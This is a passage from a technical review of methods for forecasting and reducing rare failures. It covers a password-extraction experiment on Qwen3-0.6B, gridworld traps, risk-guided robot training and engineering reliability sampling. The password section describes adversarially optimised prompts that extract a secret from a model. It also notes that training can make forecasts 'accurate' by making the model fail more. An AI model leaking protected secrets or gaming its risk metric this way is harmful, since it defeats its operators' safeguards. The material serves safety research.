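Training can make the forecast more accurate by making the model more likely to fail. In an illustrative run on one secret password, the forecast chance that the model would reveal the password on the riskiest prompt was initially 35%, and the actual chance was 93%. After training, the forecast was 97.8% and the actual chance was 98.3%.

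The main experiments prevent this with a gradient mask, which discards an input's gradient if gradient descent would raise that input's risk score. A deployment input therefore contributes only when the line underestimates its risk. An input used to fit the line contributes only when lowering its score would reduce the forecast error. The mask treats each score separately, so a change in shared weights could still raise another input's risk.

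### Passwords and gridworlds

In the first task, the system prompt gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a one-token password and told the model never to reveal it. A single forward pass through the model gives the exact probability that the next token is the password. About 0.3% of the prompts ended in text optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts contained about three.

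Training on these gradients cut the worst prompt's chance of extracting the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, measured on passwords held out from training. Supervised fine-tuning, which directly minimises the log probability of revealing the password, did equally well when Schwarzer and Niekum gave it roughly the same number of passes through the model.

The forecastability loss did better on the other two measures. It reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, compared with less than 20-fold for supervised fine-tuning, and changed the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations less than a hundredth as much as supervised fine-tuning did. Supervised fine-tuning took ten times as many optimiser steps, which may account for part of that difference. The forecastability loss also improved the forecast in a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, though by a smaller factor. That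 trial did not include supervised fine-tuning.

In the second task, the policy had to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. Regret, the amount by which a policy's expected return falls short of the best possible, can be computed exactly here by working backwards from the last move. The forecastability loss cut the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, and supervised fine-tuning on average regret cut it by a factor of 2.6. The return on ordinary layouts also rose, by factors of 1.27 and 1.18 respectively. The policy evidently still had room to improve at its ordinary task, so the result may not carry over to a fully trained one.

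In both tasks, the rare event is a kind of input that appeared in the training data, so the experiments don't show that the loss can reduce failures nobody has found. They also don't compare the loss with training that directly minimises the worst outcomes, which would be a stronger baseline on safety than training on an average.

### Robots that practise in risky situations

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* covers five robot tasks. A small network learns to predict failure from past attempts, and its risk scores determine which situations are used to train a specialist policy. In use, a gate switches to the specialist when the predicted risk is high and uses the original policy otherwise.

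The situations with the highest risk scores are not always the best ones to train on. The gradient estimate has the lowest variance when each situation s is sampled in proportion to P(s) times the length of g(s), where P(s) is the situation's probability and g(s) is the gradient it contributes. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* warns that ranking situations by failure risk may not rank them by gradient size. Some failures are unavoidable, and a near miss can teach the policy a lot.

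The two rankings differ greatly in the running example. In a situation that adds 4 to the output, half of the runs fail and the derivative of p is 0.40, the largest possible value. In a situation that adds 8, nearly every run fails, but the derivative is 0.00013, the same as in an ordinary run. A sampler guided by risk would choose the second situation more often, even though a small change in θ barely changes p there.

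The study oversamples risky situations and corrects for this approximately, but its training losses also include other terms and filters. The paper states that the resulting updates are not unbiased gradients of the failure risk. Its results are therefore better evidence about where to collect training data than about how to differentiate p.

The table shows failure rates in percent. For the first two tasks, the "random" and "risk-guided" columns give the best result within the same number of training rounds.

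| Task | Original policy | Random situations | Random, with gate | Risk-guided, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot (simulated) | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| ManiSkill (simulated arm) | 5.84 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| LIBERO (simulated arm) | 1.87 | 1.82 | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| RoboTwin (simulated arms) | 14.40 | 20.70 | 14.00 | 13.30 |
| Picking up a banana (real arm) | 11.15 | 18.05 | 8.53 | 3.72 |

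Only the walking robot failed rarely. Its comparison of the two training methods is one of the least controlled, because they used different amounts of data and different settings. Further training and a retuned gate brought the robot's failure rate down to 0.015%. Most of that last improvement came from the gate, since three more rounds of training with the gate fixed lowered the rate only from 0.0248% to 0.0243%.

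ManiSkill gives cleaner evidence of the training's effect, because both methods used the same optimiser settings and the specialist acted all the time. After 12 rounds, the failure rate was 2.34% with risk-guided training and 3.36% with training on random situations.

The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. Those comparisons matched the amount of policy training but didn't account for training the risk predictor, which took 40,000 extra scenes for LIBERO. The difference between the two gated policies on LIBERO was small enough to be due to chance. The real robot arm made 50 weighted attempts, which give about as much information as 12 unweighted ones.

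Without the gate, concentrating on risky situations made the specialists fail more often than the original policies on LIBERO (2.13% against 1.87%) and RoboTwin (16.30% against 14.40%). The gate prevents much of this increase by using the original policy in situations it classifies as safe, but the robot then has to store both policies. On these two tasks, the gate also needs information that only the simulator provides.

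### Decades of engineering design

Engineers have optimised under a limit on failure probability for longer than anyone else, since at least the 1990s. In reliability-based design optimisation, they minimise an objective function while keeping p below the limit. Each new design needs its own estimate of p, so the sampler has to adapt as the design changes, just as it has to adapt to a changing model during training.

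Chaudhuri, Kramer and Willcox, in *Information Reuse for Importance Sampling in Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, reduce the cost by reusing what the sampler learned from earlier designs:

1. Estimate p for the current design with importance sampling.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the weighted failures and store it.
3. For the next design, mix the stored Gaussians from nearby designs, giving closer designs more weight, and use the mixture as the proposal.
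4. If there are no nearby designs, find the most likely failure and centre a new proposal there.

Steps 2 and 3 need no extra simulation runs because they reuse the samples from step 1 and the stored Gaussians. The method assumes that similar designs fail in similar ways.

They tested it on a gearbox with six design variables and a rocket combustor with four, each with three random inputs. p could be at most 0.001 for each of the gearbox's three kinds of failure and 0.005 for the combustor. The true probabilities were unknown, but the algorithm kept sampling until the estimated relative error was below 1% for the gearbox and 5% for the combustor, or it reached the sample limit.

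Reuse cut the number of samples by about 51% for the gearbox and 76% for the combustor, compared with building a new proposal for every design. Chaudhuri and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same sequence of designs, so these figures measure the difference in sampling, not in the quality of the final design. For the combustor, the version without reuse reached the limit of 10,000 samples on most designs, so the saving would have been larger if both versions had continued to the same accuracy. Each combustor run took about 20 seconds, and the search needed more than 25,000 runs, or nearly six days of processor time, to find its first acceptable design.

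The gearbox search used no gradients. The combustor search estimated them by finite differences, changing one design variable at a time and re-estimating p each time. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that accurate gradients of a failure probability are usually hard to get, although there is often no alternative to using gradients when a problem has many design variables.

Finite differences amplify the noise in estimates of p. In the running example, suppose two independent estimates of p each have 5% noise. If their θ values are 0.01 apart, the noise in the estimated derivative is about 1.7 times the true derivative. If they are 0.1 apart, the noise falls to about 22% of the true derivative, but the estimate is also 23% too high because p curves upwards. Each extra parameter also needs at least one more estimate of p.

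The fitted Gaussians may also be less accurate than they appear. In a two-input example with p near 0.01, the fitted proposal had half the estimated error of a standard one for the same number of samples. But the second input has a variance of 9, and its variance under the fitted Gaussian is only 0.88. Because this is less than half the original variance, the importance weights have infinite variance.

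The gearbox has Gaussian inputs and uses the same kind of fit, so its true error may exceed the estimated 1%, and the algorithm may stop sampling too early. The combustor's inputs lie within fixed ranges, which keeps the weights bounded and the variance finite. Lorek and colleagues' lower limit on the variance would remove the problem for the gearbox too, though it might reduce the saving.
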